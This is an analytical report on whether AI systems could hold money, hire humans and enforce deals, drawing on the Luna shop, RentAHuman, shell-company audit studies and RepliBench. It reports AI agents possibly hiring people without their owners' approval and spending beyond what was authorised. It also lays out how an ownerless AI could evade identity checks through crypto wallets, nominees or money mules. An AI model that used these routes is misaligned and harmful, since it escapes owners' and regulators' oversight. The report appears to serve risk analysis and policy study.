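The staff member then said there had already been several conversations about the lateness and asked Luna to think about whether "this is really the right fit". The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Petersson admitted this was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after this question, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

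Petersson argues that a human manager would have acted much sooner. Lateness is one of the easiest faults for an employer to notice, so this failure is a bad sign for an AI that has to supervise work it can't see. Luna knew about the lateness and had written a rule against it, but didn't connect the two until somebody prompted it. Better memory might fix this, but an AI hiring people without permission wouldn't have a company like Andon Labs to remind it.

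The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in about five months. Time attributed this partly to Luna's lenient management, according to Mint. One worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Another told Time how he felt about having an AI boss: "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." He is a clear example of transactional compliance, since he dislikes what his employer represents and hopes that AI managers don't become common, but still works there for the wages.

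### Hiring that nobody approved

An AI that paid someone to do something its owner had not wanted would be a different kind of case. In their study of RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence that people used the site's automated channels for abuse, but only suggestive evidence that AI agents went beyond what their users had approved.

One example was an account called "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that an AI assistant may have been passing parts of its work to people without the programmer's knowledge. But the programmer may equally have asked it to find help, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was running the account.

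Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and holes for cameras. The account wrote, "I need a body", and received 31 applications. An AI may well have written that posting, but its user could have told it to. Qazinform noted that people often seemed to set up the tasks themselves, partly as experiments or role play. Neither posting is good evidence that an AI spent money against its owner's wishes.

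The shops show why such cases may be hard to recognise. Andon Labs approved running a business and hiring staff, but left Luna to choose the applicants and Mona to order the eggs. An owner who gives an AI a broad goal and a credit card has authorised a wide range of payments without considering each one. If the AI then hired someone for a task the owner would have refused, the payment might look like any other until the owner asked what it was for.

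## How could an AI hold money, and what do identity checks stop?

Luna could pay its shop's suppliers because Andon Labs had given it a company card. The company, rather than Luna, had to prove its identity to the bank. Identity checks make little difference when an AI spends its owner's money with permission, because they apply to the owner.

An AI could also misuse an account that somebody gave it for another purpose. Suppose a dental practice lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the agent sends £300 to a stranger for an errand unrelated to the practice. The bank has identified the practice correctly and the login is genuine, so an identity check would not flag the payment. A spending limit, a fraud alert or a bookkeeper who reads the statements might stop it. The bank's records would later help the practice find out who received the money.

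Identity checks matter most to an AI with funds that no human controls. It might have stolen the money, as in Ord's scenario, or made it by trading, as in Karnofsky's. It has no owner whose name it can use, so to deal with a business that checks its customers, it has to deceive the business, find a person to stand in for it, or rely on the business neglecting the check.

### What a bank wants to know

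The international rules on identity checks come from the Financial Action Task Force, an organisation that sets standards against money laundering. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. Governments write them into national law, which requires banks and other businesses to carry out the checks.

A know-your-customer check usually starts with a name, a date of birth and an address, which the business compares with official documents. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, quotes a firm in St Kitts that sets up companies for clients. The firm asked for certified copies of a passport or driving licence, two utility bills and two reference letters, one from a bank. If the customer is a company, the business should also identify the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls that company.

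The business is then supposed to judge how risky the customer is. It should ask riskier customers for more information, such as evidence of where their wealth came from, and turn some away. After opening an account, banks also have to watch for suspicious payments and report them to the authorities.

An AI has no passport or date of birth, so it can't honestly pass an identity check in its own name. Setting up a company doesn't solve this, because the company needs a human owner to show the bank. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) point out in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft of their study of banks, that a bank has to confirm both that the owner's passport is genuine and that the person in it really controls the company. A bank could correctly verify the passport and still open an account for a company that an AI controls.

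### From earning the money to paying a worker

Suppose an AI with no owner earns $400 by translating instruction manuals and wants to pay a courier $40 of it. If it finds the translation work on a freelance website, the site will often ask for identification from whoever receives the $400. Some gig platforms require little more than a working payment card from clients who post jobs, but a bank has normally already identified the cardholder. Payment firms that hold customers' money generally have to check their identities too, though the rules differ between countries and may be lighter for small sums.

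The AI can avoid the early checks by using cryptocurrency. Software can create a wallet without anyone's approval, because a wallet is essentially a secret key that controls funds recorded on a shared ledger. If the translation client pays into that wallet and the courier accepts payment from it, as workers on RentAHuman can, neither payment has to go through a bank.

The courier will probably face an identity check before he can spend the $40 in a supermarket, because most large economies require exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money to identify their customers. But this check doesn't show the exchange who paid him. Investigators could ask him about the job, but he might know only the name on a chat account.

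Many cryptocurrency payments use stablecoins, tokens whose issuer aims to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The largest issuers can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, for example at the request of the police, so an AI that kept its savings in stablecoins could lose access to them. Bitcoin has no issuer with that power, but its price is much less stable. Somebody has to work out which wallet belongs to the AI before an issuer can freeze it, and freezing the wallet won't undo work that people have already done for the AI.

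### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

These barriers work only if businesses make the checks. Findley and colleagues tested whether they do by trying to obtain shell companies in about 2010 and 2011. A shell company has no real business, but it can legally own property and hold a bank account, which software cannot. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but the rules forbid selling one that nobody can trace to its owner.

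The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted to reduce his taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. In the baseline e-mail he came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions, assigned at random, made him look riskier, mentioned the rules or offered extra money.

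In 22% of replies, firms did not ask for any identity documents. In another 26%, they asked for something weaker than certified photo identification, which the researchers took as the standard. More than half of the e-mails got no reply, so only 8.4% of all e-mails in the international sample, and 9.2% in a separate American one, led to an offer with no documents required. To get such an offer, a customer would have had to contact an average of about 12 firms in the international sample and 11 in the American one.

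Some of the silent firms might have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers wrote to them again, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% still did not answer, so caution probably doesn't explain most of the silence.

Sending eleven fruitless e-mails takes a person little effort and software almost none. But a few firms threatened to report the consultant to the police, so approaching more firms also raises the risk of exposure.

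The consultant's apparent risk made less difference than the rules intend:

| Version of the e-mail | Offers with no documents, international sample | Offers with no documents, American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Consultant from a corrupt country, working in government procurement | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Consultant with signs of a link to terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Mentions the international rules | 9.0% | 9.8% |
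| Mentions the rules and penalties | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | not tested |

Signs of terrorism significantly reduced offers in both samples. Signs of corruption did not, even though a government procurement consultant who wants secrecy "in case of any complications" is an obvious warning sign. Mentioning penalties had a significant effect only in the American sample, where the e-mail named the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority. Firms seem to have worried more about an agency that could pursue them than about a distant international body.

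The offer of extra money is the most direct test of whether an AI could buy its way past a check. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of firms "can be bribed to flout international rules", but their figures give only weak support for this. Among firms that replied, the share asking for certified documents fell from 34% for the baseline e-mail to 28% when the consultant offered to pay more. The share asking for weaker documents rose from 30% to 35%, but the share asking for none fell from 16% to 12%, and refusals became more common. The money may have bought a laxer check from some firms, but it didn't make an anonymous company easier to get. It may have put firms off because an offer to overpay looks suspicious.

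Where the firm was based mattered more than what the consultant offered. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without identity documents, but only eight in developed countries and 12 in developing ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) likewise reports that firms in rich OECD countries obeyed the rules less than those in developing countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without documents. In the American sample, only ten replies asked for certified documents.

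These differences show that identity checks can work. Several countries that regulate company-formation firms had nearly perfect records, and some of them are much poorer than the United States, so the cost of checking can't be the main obstacle.

The researchers only measured offers, though, and did not buy any companies. A firm that asked for no identification in its first e-mails might have wanted a passport before it filed the papers. Even with a company, the anonymous customer would still have needed somewhere to put the money.

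### Have the checks become stricter?

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% led to an offer that required no documents, compared with 8.7% in the first round. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of approaches, although refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

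The researchers call the comparison tentative because they searched for firms differently the second time and the industry had changed. The small rise may mean nothing. But although governments had spent the decade tightening the rules on company ownership, the figures show no sign that anonymous companies became harder to get.

Public registers of company owners were one of the main reforms, but they relied on owners to declare themselves without proof. The British register at the time listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". An AI could fill in such a form as easily as a person could.

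Regulators watch banks more closely than the firms that sell companies, and have fined some banks billions of dollars. For *Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally set up a dozen companies around the world and sent more than 15,000 e-mails to about 5,000 banks asking for accounts. They varied where the company was based, as a sign of risk, and how much revenue it claimed. Despite this scrutiny from regulators, the banks responded only slightly to risk and not at all to revenue. PoliSciData's *Global Experiment* lists the study as published in 2025.

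In the 2021 draft, the companies' claimed revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, yet the banks treated the largest much like the smallest. When a company looked especially risky, banks were more likely to ignore or refuse it, but those that stayed interested did not check it more carefully. Findley and colleagues think staff were following standard procedures instead of judging each customer.

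Such procedures would hinder even a rich AI, which could not count on its money to win an exception from a bank that requires a passport from every customer. But they would also help it, because a bank that works through a checklist may not notice what is odd about a customer whose documents are in order. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner.

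Banks answered only 22.7% of the approaches, and a first answer does not mean the bank will open an account. The experiments also provide little evidence about checks that go beyond e-mail, such as a visit to a branch, which would be much harder for software than writing a letter.

### How AI systems do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied whether AI systems could get resources for themselves. In 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself over the internet without permission. It later summarized two years of testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the tasks in this area included obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks. AI systems' success rate on simplified versions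 of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. The institute still thought it unlikely that an AI could copy itself in the real world.

The 60% figure covers several skills, so it isn't the rate at which AI systems passed identity checks. A simplified check is also easier to pass than a real one, because a bank can ask further questions or close the account a week later. Still, AI systems have improved since mid-2025, and the earlier results give no reason to think scores stopped rising at 60%.

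Keeping money is a separate skill from getting it, as the losses at Luna's shop showed. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how well AI agents spend a client's money when they control a wallet. It ran 12 model configurations on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions with live data. In 108 encounters, a seller asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and the agent did so in 52 of them.

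A careless human shopper might make the same mistake, but could often get a refund or dispute the card payment. The agents in the benchmark used x402, a payment scheme that lets a client authorise an agent to buy data one request at a time. Once a payment has settled on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records it, the agent can't reverse it. An AI spending its own money would have no client to replace what it lost, and anyone it hired could discover that asking for payment twice sometimes works.

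### What a payment reveals about the person behind it

When an AI agent pays with its owner's card, the bank knows who the cardholder is, but the shop and the bank may not know that software placed the order. The payment record therefore leads to a responsible person, but does not show whether that person chose the purchase or only gave the agent a card and a budget.

A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet usually leaves a public record of the two wallets, the amount and the time, but not of anyone's name. If the client bought the cryptocurrency on an exchange that checks its customers, investigators may be able to follow the money back to the client. If the AI earned it directly from other wallets, the trail may never lead to a person responsible for the AI.

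In both cases the account or wallet is easier to identify than the decision-maker. RentAHuman had a similar problem when it labelled automated postings as human. A scheme could identify the decision-maker more reliably by requiring the owner to approve each purchase and recording the approval, but it would lose much of the convenience of having an agent shop. It also would not affect an AI that paid by other means.

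### Borrowing a person's identity

An AI that can hire people could hire one to pass the identity check. Companies often do something similar by paying a nominee, a professional stand-in, to serve as their director or secretary. Findley and colleagues note that one nominee may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. A bank will learn nothing about the owner by examining the nominee's passport, however carefully.

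Criminals use money mules in a similar way. A money mule receives money in their own account and passes it on, usually for a share. The bank may have identified the mule correctly, because the mule is a real customer with real documents. Some mules know that the money comes from crime, while others believe they have a job processing payments from home and don't know that they are risking prosecution.

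Remote workers from North Korea have shown that borrowed identities can also help people earn money. They had the skills for technical jobs at American companies, but sanctions barred the companies from employing them. They got the jobs by posing as other people, some with the help of accomplices in the United States. American prosecutors have charged both the workers and their accomplices, and some of the accomplices have gone to prison.

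An AI without an owner would be in a similar position, able to do paid work but unable to take the job under its own name. It might lack some of the North Koreans' advantages, though, since they were people who could appear on a video call and they had a government's support. Their helpers also became a weakness, because American police could arrest someone living in the United States much more easily than a programmer in Asia.

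Identity checks therefore make it more expensive for an AI to hold money, even when they don't prevent it. A helper who understands the arrangement will want to be paid for their time and for the risk of losing their bank account or going to prison. The AI also has to trust the helper with everything it earns. The bank treats the money as belonging to the person who showed the passport, and that person could keep it just by changing the password.

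## How can an employer that is only software check the work it pays for?

Suppose an AI manages a holiday flat and hires a cleaner to prepare it between guests. The AI can't see how long she works or how well. An electronic lock could record when she comes and goes, but not whether she scrubbed the bath or only rinsed it. The AI has to base her pay on some signal of what she did, such as photographs or the next guest's rating, and the signal may be wrong. A guest might complain about a clean flat or fail to notice a dirty one.

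Human employers have the same principal-agent problem, and economists developed the theory with them in mind. But a human owner who doubts the photographs can go and look at the bath, which an employer that is only software cannot do.

### What a poor check costs

Suppose that cleaning the flat properly costs the cleaner $40 in time and effort. The AI pays her a bonus *b*, and nothing else, if the next guest rates the flat as clean. Guests do so with probability 0.9 if she has cleaned it and 0.5 if she hasn't. She therefore expects 0.9*b* − 40 if she cleans and 0.5*b* if she stays at home. Cleaning is worth her while when

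0.9*b* − 40 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 40 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 100.

The bonus must be at least $100. She earns it nine times out of ten, so the AI pays $90 on average for work that costs her $40.

Now suppose the AI judges her work from photographs that barely show dirt. A clean flat passes with probability 0.6 and a dirty one with probability 0.5. The bonus has to rise to 40 / (0.6 − 0.5) = $400, and the average payment is 0.6 × 400 = $240, so the weaker check makes the same cleaning far more expensive. If a clean flat is worth $150 to the AI, it can afford a cleaner when it uses guest ratings but not these photographs.

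Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain if the worker is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average pay. The cleaner in the example is risk neutral, but her pay is also assumed never to fall below zero. If she could pay the AI a deposit of $50 under guest ratings, or $200 under photographs, the AI's average cost would fall to $40 in both cases. Few people would pay a stranger online a $200 deposit for the chance to clean a flat, though. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, study the more realistic case where pay has a floor. In that case, a less noisy signal directly saves the employer money, although it also changes how hard the worker wants to work.

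Most people also dislike risking their wages, so a cleaner who could lose $400 because of a bad photograph will probably want extra pay.

### When another check is worth having

The AI could add more signals, such as the lock's record of how long she stayed. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) called a signal valuable if a contract that uses it can make both the employer and the worker better off. He showed that a signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about effort that the outcome doesn't already give.

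Let *x* be the outcome, *y* the extra signal and *a* the worker's effort. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* can be written as *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*), because someone who knows the outcome then learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Any other signal has some value, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists believe this is the most robust result in the field, and extends it to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical shortcut fails.

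A signal can also protect an honest worker. Holmstrom describes a repairman paid according to how long a machine keeps running. If the principal can tell which part failed, it should pay him more when that part was outside his control. Likewise, an AI that knows the water was cut off on Tuesday should not blame the cleaner for a bath left dirty that day.

Checks cost money, so the AI needs to know how much each is worth. Suppose it adds a second, independent check that is as accurate as the guest ratings, and pays only if the flat passes both. A clean flat passes both with probability 0.81 and a dirty one with probability 0.25, so the average payment falls from $90 to about $58. The AI should be willing to spend up to $32 on the extra check. A second check is worth more to an employer with poor information. If both checks are only as accurate as the photographs, the average payment falls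 from $240 to about $131, so the extra check is worth up to $109.

### Paying for the part that shows

Adding more measurements can backfire when a job has several parts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that rewarding the part an employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the test material and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her classes the answers to a test.

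A cleaner paid by guest ratings might similarly polish the taps and ignore the mould behind the wardrobe. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus in such cases, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. An employer can also split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest.

Neither remedy suits an AI very well. A fixed wage gives the cleaner no financial reason to turn up unless the AI can at least tell when she is absent. Splitting the work still leaves somebody with the part that the AI can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay. An AI supervises everybody from a distance, so it would probably have to rely heavily on performance pay and accept the distortions it causes.

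### Four checks from a distance

For work with right answers, such as transcribing receipts, the AI can test workers by mixing in receipts it has already transcribed. If one receipt in 20 is a test, the tests use up a twentieth of the wage bill. They catch people who type at random, but can miss someone who is careless only with the difficult receipts or who has learned to recognise the tests. They don't work for questions whose answers the AI doesn't know. Tests that are too hard can also punish honest workers, so the AI would need to try them on people it trusts.

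An AI can check work without already knowing the right answer by hiring two people to do the same task and comparing the results, but this doubles the wages. If the two disagree, the AI may have to pay a third person to settle it. Agreement is good evidence only when the workers are independent. Two people who paste the same question into the same chatbot may agree, and so may one person with two accounts. The method also works poorly for some physical jobs, since two couriers can't both deliver the same parcel.

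An employer that is only software can ask workers for photographs and location data as evidence, and these cost very little. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* describes a RentAHuman posting in which an account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS data left in the files. Another system on the site fed workers' reports of phone calls into software without human review. A photograph can show that somebody was on the glacier, but not what was outside the frame, and the file may be fake.

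An AI could also hire a second person to inspect the work. Suppose the inspector always notices an uncleaned flat. If he visits every time, the cleaner's pay can fall to $40. If he visits one flat in four at random, a cleaner who does nothing still gets paid three times out of four, so her pay has to rise to $40 / (1 − 0.75) = $160. Inspecting every flat saves $120 in pay per flat but adds three-quarters of a visit on average, so it is cheaper if a visit costs less than $160.

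Holmstrom notes that very rare inspections can be enough if they are accurate and the penalty for failing is high. Companies can dismiss a worker or sue for damages, but an AI that hires strangers can often do little more than withhold the pay. The AI can't see the inspector's effort either. He might file a report without visiting the flat, or split the money with the cleaner. The AI could occasionally test him by sending him to a flat whose condition it already knows, but it would have to pay for those visits too.

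### Workers who hand the job to a chatbot

Researchers who run online surveys also pay strangers they can't see, and since 2023 they have worried that many of them are using chatbots. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report that published estimates of this use range from 0% to 35%. Some of the higher estimates come from tasks that tempt people to use AI, such as summarising scientific text.

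Some of the evidence is indirect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. But people also copy text for reasons other than using an LLM, such as saving a draft.

Sehgal and colleagues matched the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most of these people also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have.

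Cheating was rare, but researchers almost never punished it. They approved 99.7% of unassisted submissions and 99.6% of assisted ones. Among assisted submissions to studies that had banned AI, they paid for all 60 that had a recorded payment decision. In the cleaning example, the bonus depends on how much effort raises the chance of passing. Here, working unaided raises that chance so little that no realistic bonus could persuade a worker to do it. AI help was more common in studies that paid more, though these may have differed in other ways.

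How often paid workers use AI depends heavily on where the employer recruits them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced it but did not always improve the answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers and found that 44% had noticed AI use in their own data. Most of them had expected it, yet half were unsure what precautions to take.

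### Agents that pose as workers

A worker could go further and have an AI agent do the whole job. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that produced coherent survey responses and evaded his checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform. Prolific and similar companies track each person's identity, device and behaviour over many studies, so an agent would need a believable history. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Even so, later evidence partly supports them.

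In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents, 211 people who took the survey in person, and participants from seven platforms. They kept the five tests that separated people from agents best, including one based on typing patterns. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. So did 6% of participants on Prolific, which was not significantly higher, and 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers rather than agents.

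The tests always caught six agents whose designers knew nothing about them. One expert who knew everything about the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. An AI employer should therefore keep its tests secret and change them often. That cost would deter fewer fakers if the job paid $50, and it will probably fall as AI gets cheaper. An employer with weak checks also has to offer larger bonuses, which makes faking more profitable.

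AI agents may be easier to detect by their behaviour than by their writing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than guessing when agents imitated a whole person. The agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these worked better than the best existing detector.

### Photographs of deliveries that never happened

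An AI that needs text can usually write it itself, so it would be more likely to hire people for physical jobs. Photographs are the most obvious evidence that such a job was done, but they can be faked. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes an order in Austin, Texas, that a driver accepted and immediately marked as delivered. The driver submitted an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted it online beside a photograph of his actual door. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded Hobart.

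Hobart suspected that the driver had copied the door from photographs of earlier deliveries, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). If so, photographs taken to prove real deliveries had made the fake more convincing. The trick should stay rare, according to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*, because DoorDash normally accepts only photographs taken inside its own app. An AI that receives pictures by e-mail wouldn't have that protection.

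Customers can fake pictures too. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain) reports a café's complaint about a refund claim, and *How An L.A. Deep-dish Pizzeria Beat An AI Photo Scam* (Goldstein, 2026) calls a similar scam on DoorDash increasingly common. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often people fake such pictures. People can also commit delivery fraud without AI. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to make the company pay for deliveries that never took place.

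Even a genuine photograph may not show who did the work. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* found delivery drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts to get around background checks. This also weakens the argument that a platform can catch cheats from its records of workers, since a cheat can work under an honest person's account.

### What software can and can't watch

An AI can read every report it receives, at any hour, without getting bored. It can hire 50 people at once and compare their work, which helps to separate bad luck from laziness. If all the couriers in a town are late on the same afternoon, a storm probably delayed them. It can also track each person's work from job to job. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, leaving out the 5% of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions would have cut the rate of AI assistance from 1% to 0.4%. An employer would have to identify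 those workers first, which is easier with regular staff than with strangers hired for a single errand.

Watching is useful only if the AI acts on what it sees. Luna, for example, tolerated an employee's lateness at its shop for months. Even a stricter AI manager couldn't go and look at the shop, whereas Hobart knew his dinner was missing because he was at home waiting for it. An AI learns about a physical place only through people or devices, and somebody has to install the devices.

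Some jobs need much less watching than others. The list below runs from the easiest to verify to the hardest:

| Work | What the AI can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account or renting a server | Whether the login works | Whether the worker kept a copy of the password |
| Transcribing or labelling | Known answers and duplicate workers | Shared errors, or a chatbot doing the work |
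| Delivering a parcel to someone the AI can contact | The recipient's confirmation | Damage, or a recipient who lies |
| Photographing a distant place | Location data and other pictures | A fake, or anything outside the frame |
| Cleaning or repairing a building | Photographs, ratings or an inspector | Poor work behind a good surface |
| Giving an honest opinion | Consistency with earlier answers | What the person really thinks |
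| Keeping a secret | Whether a leak has become visible | Anything the person has said in private |

If opening an account takes effort the worker values at $40 and the AI can test the login itself, someone who does nothing has almost no chance of passing, so the AI needs to pay little more than $40. But a person hired to keep quiet may look the same to the AI whether or not they have told the police. If someone who talked and someone who stayed silent would both pass every check, the gap in the bonus formula is zero, and a bonus of any size would reward both.

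## What keeps a deal honest when the employer is anonymous and no court will help?

Suppose an employer using an anonymous account offers a photographer $100 for pictures of every shop on a street. Whoever goes first risks being cheated. If she sends the pictures first, the employer can keep them without paying, and if the employer pays first, she can keep the money without taking any pictures.

People accept this risk partly because a court could make a cheat pay damages. But courts generally refuse to enforce illegal bargains. A clerk who sells a confidential file can't sue for an unpaid bribe, and the buyer can't sue if the file never arrives. When the employer is an AI, even a lawful deal may leave the worker with nobody to sue.

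### Who could the worker sue?

No legal system recognises an AI as a person who can make a contract or appear in court. But if the AI acts for an identifiable owner, the law can treat its promises as the owner's. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) shows how. It is a template from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, and has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it.

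Under this one, the parties can agree on their own procedure for deciding who is responsible for an automated system's actions. Otherwise, its actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't disown an action just because the outcome was unexpected. If a dental practice's AI agent hires a courier, the practice would find it hard to refuse to pay him because it had expected the agent to use the post.

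Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies. *Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, starts from automated share trading. The traders don't know each price in advance, but their software follows fixed rules, so they can be held to have intended the trades. An AI that sets terms using its own judgement is a harder case. The firm quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to such a system don't show clearly enough what its owner intended. An instruction like "grow the business" could cover almost anything, unlike "hire a courier for up to £40".

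JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, examines this problem in the jobs that AI agents post on RentAHuman. A worker's contract might be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform, and the law has not settled which of them an unpaid worker could sue. The commentary also cites a 1986 thought experiment in which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back all its own shares. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. Such a company could sign contracts and be sued, although it would still have to satisfy a bank that wants to see a human owner.

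An AI with no owner and no company offers a worker none of this protection. It also can't sue a worker who keeps its advance, so she has little to fear from the law.

Even a clear right to payment may be worth little on a small job, because a legal claim would cost most people far more than a typical RentAHuman posting offers. The researcher who tested the site and never got paid would have gained little by suing, even if he had known whom to sue.

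### When future business is worth more than cheating

The photographer may still get paid if the AI wants to hire her again. Economists use the term "relational contract" for a bargain that both sides keep because they value future dealings, not because a court would enforce it.

Let *w* be the payment the AI would save by cheating, and *v* the value to it of each later deal after paying the worker. Let *d* be a number between 0 and 1 that combines the AI's patience with the chance that the relationship survives until the next deal. The next deal is then worth *dv* today, the one after that *d*²*v*, and so on. Together, the later deals are worth

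*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* / (1 − *d*).

The AI stays honest if *dv* / (1 − *d*) is at least *w*.

Suppose the AI pays the photographer $100 a month for pictures worth $130 to it, so *w* is $100 and *v* is $30. If *d* is 0.9, the future deals are worth 0.9 × 30 / 0.1 = $270, and the AI does better by paying. If *d* is 0.7, they are worth only 0.7 × 30 / 0.3 = $70, so it gains by keeping the $100. The deal holds only if *d* is at least 100/130, or about 0.77.

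The same reasoning applies to the photographer if the AI pays in advance. She compares the effort she would save by doing nothing with her profit from later jobs.

Even a very patient AI can have a low *d* if it expects to be switched off. If it values next month at 0.99 times as much as today, but there is a one-in-four chance that somebody will shut it down or freeze its wallet before then, *d* is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74, which is too low for this deal.

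The formula also assumes that neither side knows which deal will be the last. If both know that the June job is the last, the AI has no reason to pay for it. The photographer will expect this and refuse to work in June, which makes May the last job, and the AI then has no reason to pay for that one either.

### Names that cost nothing to replace

A newspaper photographer can expect the paper to be there next month, but the owner of an online account can abandon it overnight and open another. The easier a name is to abandon, the less likely a relationship under that name is to survive, so *d* falls. Disposable names also weaken the punishment for cheating, because an AI that cheats one photographer can hire another under a new name and so loses less than the formula predicts.

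Such names often disappear quickly on dark web drug markets, which people reach through software that hides their location. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, found that half of the seller names lasted 172 days or less. They counted a nickname on each market separately, so one seller could have several names, and a name ended when its market closed. Counted this way, an estimated 9,386 sellers had 29,258 names.

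If names disappeared steadily at that rate, a trader's name would have an 89% chance of surviving another month but only a 70% chance of surviving another three. For a payer who values future gains as much as present ones, those are almost exactly the two values of *d* in the photographer's example. So a payer who hires her every month would have good reason to be honest, but one who hires her every three months would not.

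In practice, sellers' names don't disappear at such a steady rate. About a quarter of sellers stayed active for years, so a long-established name is safer than a new one. Sellers can also carry a reputation between markets by using the same cryptographic key, which lets buyers check that two accounts belong to the same person. An AI could do this too, but it could still open a second account under a new key when it wants to cheat.

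### Paying first, in parts or against a hostage

Paying in advance shifts the risk from the worker to the employer. A rich AI might accept some theft. If it prepays $20 for each errand and one worker in five disappears with the money, each completed errand costs it $25. But an employer known for paying in advance will attract thieves, so the share of workers who disappear may rise above one in five.

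Instalments reduce what either side can steal at once. If the AI pays the photographer $25 after each quarter of the street, it can save only $25 by cheating. Even when *d* is 0.7, future deals worth $70 outweigh that. But some acts, such as an official signing a permit, can't be split into parts.

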